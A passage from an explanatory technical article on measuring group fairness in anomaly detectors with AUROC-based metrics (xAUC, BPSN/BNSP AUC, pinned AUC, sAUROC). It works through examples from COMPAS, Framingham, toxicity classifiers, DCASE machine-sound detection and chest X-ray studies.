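Comparing the groups' ROC curves makes sense if each group will get its own threshold. With a threshold of 2 for A and 3 for B, the FPR is 2.3% and the TPR is 50% in both groups. If the curves are identical, the user can choose any FPR and set thresholds that give both groups that FPR and the same TPR. Applying separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group when the detector runs.

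The comparison also shows whether separate thresholds could help. In the other version of the example from the previous section, B's normal cases still average 1 but its anomalies average only 2. B's AUROC is then 0.760, and both the AUROC gap and ABROCA are 0.161. Raising B's threshold to 3 still brings its FPR to A's level, but it cuts B's TPR to 16%, compared with 50% in A. No choice of threshold can make up for the lost separation, so the developer has to improve the detector or collect better data.

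The same goes for cases that are ranked only against others in their own group. A hospital might keep one reading list for children's scans and another for adults', each with its own radiologists, who read from the highest score down. If every child's score rose by a point, the order of both lists would stay the same. The AUROC within each group then measures what the radiologists care about, which is how high sick patients rank on their own list. Merging the lists would bring the problem back, because the shift would push healthy children ahead of sick adults.

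Even in these settings, an AUROC gap doesn't always mean the detector handles one group badly. Suppose normal cases average 0, mild anomalies 1 and severe anomalies 3 in both groups, again with a standard deviation of 1. If 80% of one group's anomalies are severe and only 20% of the other's are, the AUROCs are 0.938 and 0.805. The detector treats a mild case the same way in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the mix of cases. In *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data*, the distance to the nearest geological fault predicts where points occur with an AUROC of 0.89 across a whole region, but only 0.79 within 20 km of a fault. Places in the smaller area are more alike, so the same predictor separates them less well. An auditor who finds a gap between young and old patients should check whether one group's illnesses were harder to see.

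### The AUROC gap in recent audits

Researchers still use the AUROC gap as a main measure of fairness. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) audited ordinary classifiers and quantum classifiers run in simulation, using skin photographs grouped by skin tone and chest X-rays grouped by age. They also tried several ways of making the models fairer.

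The gap can shrink because the worst-served group does better or because the best-served group does worse, and a model equally poor for everyone would have a gap of zero. Franco and colleagues therefore accept a smaller gap only if the model's overall performance stays within a margin they set in advance. A quantum neural network they had trained to ignore skin tone had one of the smallest gaps on the skin photographs but failed this test.

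That margin doesn't deal with shifts. One remedy that Franco and colleagues tried penalises a model during training if the groups' average predicted probabilities differ among cases with the same true label. Applied to A and B, this penalty would pull B's averages of 1 and 3 towards A's 0 and 2. If it worked perfectly, both groups would have the same error rates at a shared threshold, but the AUROC gap would be zero both before and after, so it wouldn't show the improvement. They also report the difference between groups in the share of cases the model flags, which would show it. They treat this measure as secondary because the share also differs when one group really is sicker. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to error rates computed separately for each true label.

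Other audits from 2026 report the AUROC gap alongside error rates. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) sets limits of 0.05 on the AUROC gap and 0.10 on the gap in the share of readmissions that the model misses. The largest AUROC gap was 0.030, between types of insurance, and the largest gap in missed readmissions was 0.034, between racial and ethnic groups, so the model passed and its developers did not adjust its outputs. Groups A and B would pass the AUROC test with a gap of zero but fail the test on missed cases, because the detector misses 50% of the anomalies in A and 16% in B.

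*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly. It reports each group's AUROC and ABROCA, along with the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps at a threshold of 0.5. For groups A and B at a threshold of 2, the larger gap would be 34 percentage points. It is probably best to report both kinds of measure, because the error rates describe only one threshold and the AUROCs don't reflect where that threshold falls in each group.

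The best-known argument over the two kinds of measure concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased because its true and false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the AUROC was about the same for both groups, which it called "accuracy equity". Both sides could be right about their numbers, as in the example of A and B. Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk score on the COMPAS data and got an AUROC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. By that comparison the score works slightly better for Black defendants, but neither AUROC includes pairs of one Black and one white defendant.

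## Ranking one group's anomalies against another group's normal cases

Kallus and Zhou introduced a measure for these mixed pairs, the cross-group AUROC or xAUC. It is the chance that a random anomaly of one group outscores a random normal case of another:

$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b) = P\!\left(S^{a}_{\text{anomaly}} > S^{b}_{\text{normal}}\right).$$

The order of the letters matters. xAUC(A, B) pairs A's anomalies with B's normal cases, and xAUC(B, A) pairs B's anomalies with A's normal cases. Together with the groups' own AUROCs, they fill a two-by-two table. For groups A and B, whose normal cases average 0 and 1 and whose anomalies average 2 and 3, the table is:

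| | A's normal cases | B's normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| **A's anomalies** | 0.9214 | 0.7602 |
| **B's anomalies** | 0.9831 | 0.9214 |

The four entries average to the pooled AUROC of 0.897 worked out earlier. Unlike the pooled figure, they don't change with the groups' base rates, as long as the score distributions stay the same.

### Counting the mixed pairs

Auditors can estimate an xAUC by counting pairs, as for an ordinary AUROC. If group *a* has *M* anomalies with scores *s_i* and group *b* has *N* normal cases with scores *r_j*, then

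$$\widehat{\mathrm{xAUC}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i > r_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the anomaly scores higher and 0 otherwise. Ties can count as half.

In the eight cases from the first section, the anomalies score 9.1, 6.8 and 4.2, and the normal cases score 7.4, 5.0, 3.3, 2.5 and 1.9. A second group could have the same eight scores, each raised by 3 points because its members go through a different scanner. Its anomalies would score 12.1, 9.8 and 7.2, and its normal cases 10.4, 8.0, 6.3, 5.5 and 4.9. Each group's own AUROC is 0.80. But the first group's anomalies outscore only four, three and none of the second group's normal cases, respectively, which is 7 of 15 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.47. The second group's anomalies outscore five, five and four of the first group's normal cases, which is 14 of 15 pairs, or 0.93. If the scanner added 100 points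 instead of 3, these two cross-group AUROCs would be 0 and 1.

Applying the same increasing transformation to all scores leaves an xAUC unchanged, as it does an AUROC. Applying it to only one group's scores can change the xAUC, so xAUC can detect a shift that leaves each group's own AUROC unchanged.

The usual confidence intervals for an AUROC also work for an xAUC, and they can be wide. On a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou report an xAUC of 0.708 (standard error 0.048) for applicants under 25 and 0.802 (standard error 0.031) for those over 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

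### One threshold on both axes

An xAUC is also the area under a curve. The cross-group ROC curve, or xROC, plots the true positive rate in one group against the false positive rate in the other, with both rates taken at the same threshold. At a threshold of 2, the curve for A's anomalies and B's normal cases passes through an FPR of 15.9% and a TPR of 50%. The curve for B's anomalies and A's normal cases passes through 2.3% and 84%. The full curves are

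$$\mathrm{TPR}_A = \Phi\!\left(1 + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}_B)\right), \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_B = \Phi\!\left(3 + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}_A)\right).$$

ABROCA compares the groups at equal FPRs, which A and B reach at different thresholds. Each point on the xROC corresponds to one threshold applied to everyone. Kallus and Zhou note that decisions tend to be restricted to a single threshold where the law limits treating people differently because of their group.

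For bell-shaped scores, the area has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^{a}_{\text{anomaly}} - \mu^{b}_{\text{normal}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^{a}_{\text{anomaly}})^2 + (\sigma^{b}_{\text{normal}})^2}}\right),$$

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Moving all of B's scores upward brings its normal cases closer to A's anomalies and takes its anomalies further from A's normal cases, so the two xAUCs separate:

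| Upward shift of B | Each group's own AUROC | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.240 | 0.9998 |

With a shift of 2, the scores of A's anomalies and B's normal cases have the same distribution, so the detector ranks them at random. With a shift of 3, it usually ranks B's normal cases as more anomalous than A's anomalies.

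### What a gap can mean

Kallus and Zhou measure disparity as the difference xAUC(*a*, *b*) − xAUC(*b*, *a*). Researchers still use this difference as a target when they adjust models, although *FairPOT* (2025) takes its absolute value, which doesn't indicate which group has the higher scores.

A gap can have causes other than a shift. In the version of the example where B's anomalies average 2 instead of 3, xAUC(B, A) is 0.921, and xAUC(A, B) is still 0.760 because A's anomalies and B's normal cases have not moved. The groups' own AUROCs distinguish this case from a pure shift, which would have left B's AUROC unchanged.

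Unequal spread can also make the two xAUCs differ. Suppose normal cases average 0 and anomalies 2 in both groups, but A's anomalies and B's normal cases have a standard deviation of 2 while the other two sets have 1. Each group's own AUROC is 0.814. The xAUC is 0.760 for A's anomalies against B's normal cases, because both sets are widely spread, and 0.921 for B's anomalies against A's normal cases, because both are narrow.

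Conversely, the xAUC gap can be zero when one group is plainly worse off. If B's normal cases average 0.5 and its anomalies 1.5, both xAUCs are 0.856. At a shared threshold of 1, however, B has an FPR of 31% against 16% in A, and a TPR of 69% against 84%. The gap is zero because B's normal cases score higher than A's and its anomalies score lower by the same amount. B's own AUROC, 0.760 against 0.921 in A, reveals the problem. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem with simulated scores and concludes that auditors need both within-group and cross-group AUROC.

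Yang and colleagues go further and argue that all four entries in the table should be equal. In their example, a qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman 80% of the time but an unqualified man only 60% of the time, and the figures for men mirror these. Both gaps are zero, yet qualified people do worse against the other sex than against their own. (This can't happen if all four score distributions are bell curves with the same spread, because the two cross-group distances between means then have the same sum as the two within-group distances.) They therefore train models to raise the lowest of the four figures, which is 0.760 for A and B. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) instead requires every entry to be close to the overall AUROC. The entries for A and B differ from it by up to 0.137.

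### The COMPAS figures

Kallus and Zhou's main example is the COMPAS dispute. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of 6,167 defendants, tested it on the other 30%, and ran the evaluation 50 times. Their positive label is *not* reoffending, so a high score means that the model considers a defendant safe. The figures in Kallus and Zhou count these pairs:

| Higher score expected for | Lower score expected for | Share ranked correctly |
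|---|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender | Black reoffender | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender | White reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender | White reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender | Black reoffender | 0.813 |

We can match the convention for anomaly scores by reversing the scale, so that reoffending is the anomaly and a high score means high risk. The 0.604 is then xAUC(white, Black), the chance that a white reoffender scores as riskier than a Black non-reoffender. The 0.813 is xAUC(Black, white). Both have standard errors of about 0.02, so the gap of 0.21 is much too large to be sampling error.

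Kallus and Zhou write that "black innocents are nearly indistinguishable from actually guilty whites". This is slightly overstated, since the xAUC for that comparison is 0.604, which is better than chance, but it is far below the 0.813 for Black reoffenders against white non-reoffenders. A shift in scores between the groups would produce almost exactly this pattern. For example, risk scores could be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each combination of group and outcome. If reoffenders averaged 0.82 points above non-reoffenders in both groups, and Black defendants averaged 0.44 points above white defendants with the same outcome, each group's own AUROC would be 0.719 and the xAUCs would be 0.606 and 0.813.

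The averages also hide some extreme cases. For each white reoffender, Kallus and Zhou computed the share of Black non-reoffenders whom the model ranked as safer than that person. They found 15 white reoffenders whom it ranked as safer than nearly all of the Black non-reoffenders.

These labels have known problems. Kallus and Zhou call the negative outcome "violent recidivism", but it appears to be any rearrest within two years. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, use that outcome too and warn that arrests are a questionable stand-in for crime. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's main two-year file wrongly includes 998 reoffenders, which raises the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects true and false positive rates, because each is computed within one true label, and it probably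 has little effect on the xAUCs for the same reason.

Kallus and Zhou predicted who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, using 4,658 people from the Framingham study. The AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women. But men who developed the disease outscored women who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it outscored men who didn't in only 73.7%. If doctors used the score to prioritize preventive care, they would more often put a healthy man ahead of a woman who needed it than a healthy woman ahead of a man who needed it.

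### Toxic comments and the same table

In the same year, a team at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published very similar measures for classifiers that look for toxic online comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, group comments by the identities they mention, such as "gay" or "Muslim", whoever wrote them. Toxic comments play the part of anomalies and harmless ones the part of normal cases. For each identity, called the subgroup, they treat the rest of the data as the "background" and compute three AUROCs:

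- **Subgroup AUC** uses toxic and harmless comments from the subgroup, so it is the group's own AUROC.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless ones from the subgroup. It is xAUC, and it falls when the subgroup's harmless comments score too high.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments from the subgroup with harmless ones from the background. It is xAUC(subgroup, background), and it falls when the subgroup's toxic comments score too low.

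The three AUCs are 0.921, 0.760 and 0.983 when B is the subgroup and A is the background. The background's own AUROC fills the remaining cell of the table. Using a background also reduces the number of comparisons, since five groups have 20 xAUCs but only five BPSN AUCs and five BNSP AUCs.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a public tool that scores comments for toxicity, on 77,000 simple sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word very well, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained with added harmless examples of such terms, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

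That improvement looks less complete on another of their measures, the *average equality gap*, which compares cases with the same true label. For harmless comments it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - P\!\left(S^{\text{background}}_{\text{normal}} > S^{\text{subgroup}}_{\text{normal}}\right),$$

so it is 0 when neither set tends to score higher and 0.5 when the subgroup always does. For "homosexual" it fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. In the newer version, a harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time. Most toxic sentences now scored higher still, so the shift no longer caused many misranked pairs.

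An anomaly detector can have the same problem. Suppose A's normal cases score 0 on average and its anomalies 10, while B's score 1 and 11. Both xAUCs are then nearly 1. A shared threshold of 5 would work well for both groups, but a threshold of 2 would give an FPR of 2.3% in A and 15.9% in B. High xAUCs show that a good shared threshold exists, but the auditor still has to check whether the user has chosen one.

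### Why pinned AUC failed

The Jigsaw team had earlier tried to get the same information from one number per group. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) described a hypothetical classifier that scores comments containing "short" much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average". Its AUROC is 0.93 within each set but 0.79 when the three are combined. To find out which set causes the drop, they proposed *pinned AUC*, the AUROC of a sample from the group combined with an equally large sample from the whole data set. Pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two.

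The trouble is that a pinned AUC mixes all four cells of the table, with weights that depend on the base rates. In the A and B example, the pinned data for B come three-quarters from B and one-quarter from A. If the base rates are equal, then

$$\mathrm{pAUC}_B = \tfrac{9}{16}(0.921) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.921) + \tfrac{3}{16}(0.983) + \tfrac{3}{16}(0.760) = 0.903.$$

The pinned AUC for A is also 0.903, because the two mixed cells have the same weight whichever group is pinned. The measure therefore doesn't show which group has the inflated scores. B's pinned AUC also changes with the base rates, even when the detector gives the same scores to the same kinds of people. It rises to 0.934 if 10% of B's cases and 1% of A's are anomalies, and falls to 0.830 if those rates are swapped.

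Dixon and colleagues avoided this in their own test by making half of the template sentences toxic. In Borkan and colleagues' set of 1.8 million real comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality are. The same team's *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) warns that pinned AUC can obscure different kinds of bias unless the class distributions are carefully controlled. The three separate AUROCs avoid this problem because each compares anomalies from one set with normal cases from one set.

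### When a mixed pair is worth comparing

All these cross-group measures assume that it matters whether an anomaly in one group outscores a normal case in another. It matters when cases from all groups share one review queue. If fraud analysts start with the highest scores, for example, they review the fraud in each misranked pair after the legitimate case. It also matters when all groups share one threshold, because a threshold between the two scores of a misranked pair flags the normal case and misses the anomaly.

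Kallus and Zhou give a more general version of this argument. Suppose an agency gives more of something, such as inspections or social workers' time, to people with higher scores. Under any rule where the amount always increases with the score, xAUC(*a*, *b*) is the chance that an anomaly in *a* gets more than a normal case in *b*. But in the hospital with separate reading lists for children and adults, a child's scan never competes with an adult's, so an xAUC gap would be real but have no consequences.

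### Gaps without a faulty score

The most serious objection came from a reviewer of Kallus and Zhou's paper: even the best possible predictor could have a large xAUC gap, while a score that consistently misjudges one group's risk could have none. Suppose every case has either a 10% or a 50% chance of being an anomaly, regardless of group, and the score equals that chance. The riskier kind makes up 20% of cases in the low-risk group and 80% in the high-risk group, so the base rates are 18% and 42%. Counting ties as half, the low-risk group's anomalies outscore the high-risk group's normal cases only 43% of the time, while the high-risk group's anomalies outscore the low-risk group's normal cases 92% of the time. Nobody could improve this score without better information about each case, yet the gap is more than twice the one in the COMPAS data.

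*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) similarly argues that the differences in error rates ProPublica found in COMPAS are a direct consequence of applying an instrument free of predictive bias to groups with different reoffending rates. The reviewer also noted that COMPAS had shown no bias on an established test of whether the same score goes with the same reoffending rate in each group. That test and xAUC define a fair score differently, so they can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

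But unequal base rates alone don't create a gap between the two xAUCs. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the features of anomalies have the same distribution in both groups, the features of normal cases do too, and the model doesn't use group membership, then the score distribution for each true label is also the same in both groups. The two xAUCs must then be equal, whatever the base rates. In the example with two kinds of case, the gap arises because most of the high-risk group's normal cases are of the riskier kind.

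Differences in difficulty can have the same effect even when base rates are equal. In the earlier example of mild and severe anomalies, normal cases scored the same in both groups, so using the other group's normal cases gives xAUCs equal to the groups' own AUROCs. The gap of 0.133 again comes entirely from the mix of cases.

Kallus and Zhou reply that calling a gap unfair when base rates differ "implicitly assumes equipoise". The auditor has decided that a randomly chosen innocent person from either group should face a similar risk of being misranked, regardless of how common offending is in that group. Many people would accept this moral position for bail decisions, but measuring the gap can't justify it. The paper presents xAUC as a way to diagnose potential problems, and rescales one group's scores to close the gap mainly to illustrate how much distortion that would take. The area chair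 who summarized the reviews for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, agreed that unequal base rates were a potential weakness that Kallus and Zhou had acknowledged but not directly addressed, and didn't consider it fatal.

The objection is weaker for unsupervised anomaly detectors than for risk scores trained on outcomes. If a well-trained risk score is higher in one group, that is partly because the outcome is more common there. But an anomaly score can be higher just because the group was rare in the training data, as with the density model described earlier, even if anomalies are no more common in that group.

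## One figure per group under a shared threshold

A table of AUROCs that pairs each group's anomalies with each group's normal cases has four entries for two groups and 25 for five. An auditor comparing many groups will usually want one figure for each, and that figure should still reflect the threshold they all share. The simplest choice is the group's false positive rate at a threshold the auditor sets on the whole population.

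### Setting the threshold on everyone

The auditor first pools the anomalies of all groups and finds the highest threshold that still catches a required share of them, often 95%. The next step is to compute the FPR at that threshold separately in each group. In the two-group example, A's scores average 0 for normal cases and 2 for anomalies, B's average 1 and 3, and the groups have the same size and base rate. The results for four required shares are:

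| Required overall TPR | Shared threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 31% | 69% |
| 80% | 1.55 | 6% | 29% | 67% | 93% |
| 95% | 0.66 | 25% | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% | −0.08 | 53% | 86% | 98% | 99.9% |

B has the higher FPR in every row, but the gap depends on the required TPR. At 50% TPR, B's normal cases are 11 times as likely as A's to cause a false alarm, and at 99% only 1.6 times as likely.

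Meissen and colleagues give a practical reason for using one threshold, besides the fact that users often don't know a person's group. When groups overlap, separate thresholds would require one for each combination of groups. Two sexes, two age bands and two races make eight combinations, each with fewer cases from which to estimate a threshold.

The TPR can differ between groups even when the overall TPR is fixed. At the 95% threshold, the detector misses 9% of A's anomalies and 1% of B's, which a report of the two FPRs would leave out. The threshold also depends on each group's share of the anomalies. If the base rate is 1% in A and 10% in B, most anomalies come from B and score high, so a threshold of 1.18 still catches 95% of all anomalies. The FPRs then fall to 12% in A and 43% in B, and the detector misses a fifth of A's anomalies.

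An auditor can also fix the overall FPR, which requires only normal cases. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) sets each model's threshold to give an FPR of 20% on all patients, then reports the TPR and FPR of each subgroup. For A and B, that threshold is 1.45. The FPR is then 7% for A and 33% for B, and the TPRs are 71% and 94%. The paper also reports Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. It would be 0.64 for A and 0.61 for B, so it barely reflects the differences in FPR and TPR.

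### From one threshold to all of them

Meissen and colleagues proposed the subgroup-AUROC, or sAUROC, so that auditors wouldn't have to pick one required TPR. For every threshold, it pairs the TPR of the whole population *P* with the FPR of one group *s*, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{sAUROC}(s) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}_P\!\left(\mathrm{FPR}_s^{-1}(x)\right) dx.$$

(One formula in the paper has the subscript for the whole population on the FPR as well. That would give every group the pooled AUROC, but the text makes clear that the FPR is the group's own.)

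In the eight-case example, the first group's normal cases score 7.4, 5.0, 3.3, 2.5 and 1.9, and its anomalies score 9.1, 6.8 and 4.2. The second group's scores are all 3 points higher, so its anomalies score 12.1, 9.8 and 7.2. Each normal case in the first group adds a column to the area. The column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the fraction of all six anomalies that score higher than that case. The heights are 3/6, 5/6, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 26/30, or 0.87. The same calculation for the second group's normal cases gives 19/30, or 0.63.

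The general proof replaces the columns with a density. If *f_s* is the density of the scores of normal cases in *s*, then lowering the threshold by a small amount d*t* moves the curve to the right by *f_s*(*t*) d*t*, and therefore

$$\mathrm{sAUROC}(s) = \int \mathrm{TPR}_P(t)\, f_s(t)\, dt = P\!\left(S_{\text{anomaly}} > S^{s}_{\text{normal}}\right).$$

A group's sAUROC is the chance that a random anomaly from the whole population outscores a random normal case from that group. It is the average of the group's own AUROC and its xAUCs against other groups' anomalies, weighted by each group's share of the anomalies. Group A's sAUROC is 0.952, the average of 0.921 and 0.983, and group B's is 0.841, the average of 0.921 and 0.760.

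One minus a group's sAUROC is its average FPR over all required TPRs from 0 to 100%, which is 4.8% in A and 15.9% in B. sAUROC therefore summarizes the FPR at fixed TPR across every threshold. Unlike the groups' own AUROCs, the sAUROCs average to the pooled AUROC of 0.897 when each group is weighted by its number of normal cases.

An auditor can also compute this figure for a group with no labelled anomalies. If a small group has 500 healthy patients and no sick ones, the auditor can't compute the group's own AUROC, but can compare the healthy patients' scores with those of sick patients from other groups.

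Kallus and Zhou had already defined this quantity in 2019 as one of two "balanced" versions of xAUC and proved the averaging property, but Meissen and colleagues do not cite them.

### The same formula in a machine-sound contest

Engineers who work on machine sounds also arrived at the formula, apparently independently. Task 2 of the yearly DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) challenge is to detect faulty machines from recordings, with only normal sounds for training. The groups here are domains. In recent editions, each machine has 990 training clips from a "source" domain and 10 from a "target" domain, where the machine may run at a different speed or against different background noise.

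In 2021, the teams knew which domain each clip came from, so each domain could have its own threshold. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (2021) computes a domain's AUROC from the normal and anomalous clips of that domain only. The next year, the organisers withheld the domain of the test clips and allowed only one threshold. Dohi, Imoto and colleagues (2022), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2*, set out a new rule that compares the normal clips of domain *d* with all the anomalous clips, whichever domain they come from:

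$$\mathrm{AUC}_d = \frac{1}{N_d^{-} N^{+}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_d^{-}} \sum_{j=1}^{N^{+}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s_j^{+} > s_i^{-}\right].$$

Here *s*⁻ and *s*⁺ are the scores of normal and anomalous clips, and the *N*s are the numbers of each. Meissen and colleagues named this metric sAUROC two years later. The organisers used within-group AUROC while groups could have separate thresholds, and replaced it with this metric when all groups had to share one.

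*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2024 Challenge Task 2* (2024) and *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) give the same rule. The official task page, *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (DCASE, 2026), explains that the detector is "expected to work with the same threshold regardless of the domain". The scoring code also follows the rule. In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration...*, Mkrtchian (2026) compared an implementation of the rule with the official evaluator's logic in 2,000 randomised trials, and the results matched to machine precision.

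Dohi and colleagues state that the two domains' AUCs add up to the overall AUC when both domains have the same number of normal clips. The overall AUC is instead their average, since the sum could exceed 1.

In their results for one set of toy-car recordings, the baseline autoencoder had an AUC of 0.988 for the source domain and 0.265 for the target domain. Anomalous clips almost always outscored normal source clips but outscored normal target clips only about a quarter of the time. If half of the anomalous clips come from each domain, half of the pairs used to compute the 0.265 compare two target clips, so the target domain's own AUROC can be at most 0.53. By the same reasoning, the source domain's own AUROC must be at least 0.977. A shift in the target domain's scores therefore can't fully explain the gap, because the detector would be at best little better than chance on the target domain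 even with a separate threshold for it.

The official score is a harmonic mean, which a low value pulls down sharply. The harmonic mean of these two AUCs is 0.42, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63, though the official score also includes other machines and a partial AUC for low FPRs. Performance on the target domain has therefore decided much of the ranking. Among the top ten teams of 2022, a team's rank had a correlation of −0.86 with its target AUC and −0.03 with its source AUC. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023) reports that all eight teams that beat the baselines overall also beat them on the target domain.

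Doing well on both domains at once has proved difficult. According to Mkrtchian, the organisers found that source and target AUCs were negatively correlated across the top 20 teams of 2025, and only four teams beat the baselines on both. Some of this may come from the measure itself. In the two-group example, a larger shift raises one group's sAUROC and lowers the other's, although the detector separates each group's own anomalies equally well throughout:

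| Upward shift of B | Each group's own AUROC | sAUROC of A | sAUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.960 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.961 | 0.581 |

Teams whose systems differed only in the size of the shift would show the same negative correlation. A's figure rises even though A's scores don't change, because A's normal cases are now compared with higher-scoring anomalies from B.

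### Chest X-rays and the training mix

Meissen and colleagues used sAUROC to study how a group's share of the training data affects the detector's results for that group. Their X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR (371,110 images from a hospital in Boston), CheXpert (224,316 from Stanford), and ChestX-ray14, or CXR14 (112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health). They used only frontal images without support devices and reduced them to 128 × 128 pixels.

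Each comparison kept the number of training images constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. The comparisons were between men and women, and between patients aged up to 31 and those aged 61 and over. Only MIMIC-CXR had enough data to compare Black and white patients. Training each model ten times from different random starting points, and repeating the work with a second type of detector, produced 1,560 models in total. Half of the test images showed disease and both groups were equally represented, so a group's sAUROC in these tests is the simple average of its own AUROC and its xAUC against the other group's diseased patients.

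A group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, where white patients' results depended much less on the training mix. A straight line between the results at 0% and 100% predicted the sAUROCs in between with an average error of about 0.006 or less. Meissen and colleagues call these relationships "fairness laws" because a developer could train on the two extremes and estimate the rest.

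Leaving a group out of the training data lowered sAUROC more for women and young patients than for men and old patients. Going from only women to only men in the training data raised men's sAUROC by 0.050 and lowered women's by 0.089. Going from only young to only old patients raised old patients' sAUROC by 0.040 and lowered young patients' by 0.074.

Even with balanced training data, sAUROC differed by sex and age. It was higher for men than for women in all three collections, at 0.71 against 0.60 on CXR14. It was higher for young patients than for old ones on MIMIC-CXR, at 0.73 against 0.63, but higher for old patients in the other two collections. The main detector showed no significant difference by race. The gap between men and women was smallest when the training data was 70% female for CheXpert, 80% for MIMIC-CXR and 100% for CXR14.

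On CXR14, a random diseased patient outscored a random healthy man 71% of the time and a random healthy woman 60% of the time. Both comparisons use the same diseased patients, so the gap comes entirely from healthy women scoring higher than healthy men. The gap means that women get more false alarms, not that the detector misses more of their illnesses.

Meissen and colleagues blur this distinction when they turn to overlapping groups. They trained on MIMIC-CXR without balancing it, to reflect the hospital's actual patients, and write that "diseases were detected better in male than female patients". An sAUROC can't establish that, because if women's scores are higher whether or not they are ill, a shared threshold will catch more of the diseased women.

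The experiment is informative about false alarms, though. The gap between men and women was 0.085 among old patients and 0.042 among young ones, and the gap between young and old was 0.112 among women and 0.068 among men. Old women were worst off, and separate comparisons by sex and by age would have understated how much worse off they were.

On CXR14, sAUROC followed the training mix, while the groups' own AUROCs did not. Meissen and colleagues conclude that sAUROC is the more suitable measure of fairness, which is right for a shared threshold. It is less clear that their laws describe what they call "anomaly detection performance", since a group's sAUROC rises whenever its healthy members' scores fall relative to those of diseased patients in general. The labels add some uncertainty, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and is known to make the most mistakes for the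 oldest patients.

### Whose anomalies go undetected

Since sAUROC compares every group's normal cases with the same pool of anomalies, it can't show which group's anomalies the detector misses. Suppose normal cases average 0 in both groups, but anomalies average 2 in A and only 1 in B. Both sAUROCs are 0.841. At a shared threshold of 1, both groups have an FPR of 16%, but the detector catches 84% of A's anomalies and 50% of B's. Likewise, a DCASE system that couldn't detect faults in the target domain could get equal AUCs for the two domains.

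Kallus and Zhou's second balanced measure fills this gap. It is the chance that a random anomaly of group *g* outscores a random normal case from the whole population:

$$P\!\left(S^{g}_{\text{anomaly}} > S_{\text{normal}}\right).$$

This mirror measure is the area under a curve that plots the group's TPR against the population's FPR. In the example just given, it is 0.921 for A and 0.760 for B. In the original two-group example, where B's scores are simply one point higher, it is 0.841 for A and 0.952 for B, which ranks the groups in the opposite order from their sAUROCs. The two rankings are consistent because, at a shared threshold, B's normal cases cause more false alarms and A's anomalies are missed more often.

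The same reversal appears in Kallus and Zhou's data. The table treats reoffending (COMPAS) and coronary heart disease (Framingham) as the anomalies:

| Data and group | sAUROC | Mirror measure |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.698 | 0.766 |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.781 | 0.641 |
| Framingham, men | 0.755 | 0.785 |
| Framingham, women | 0.783 | 0.756 |

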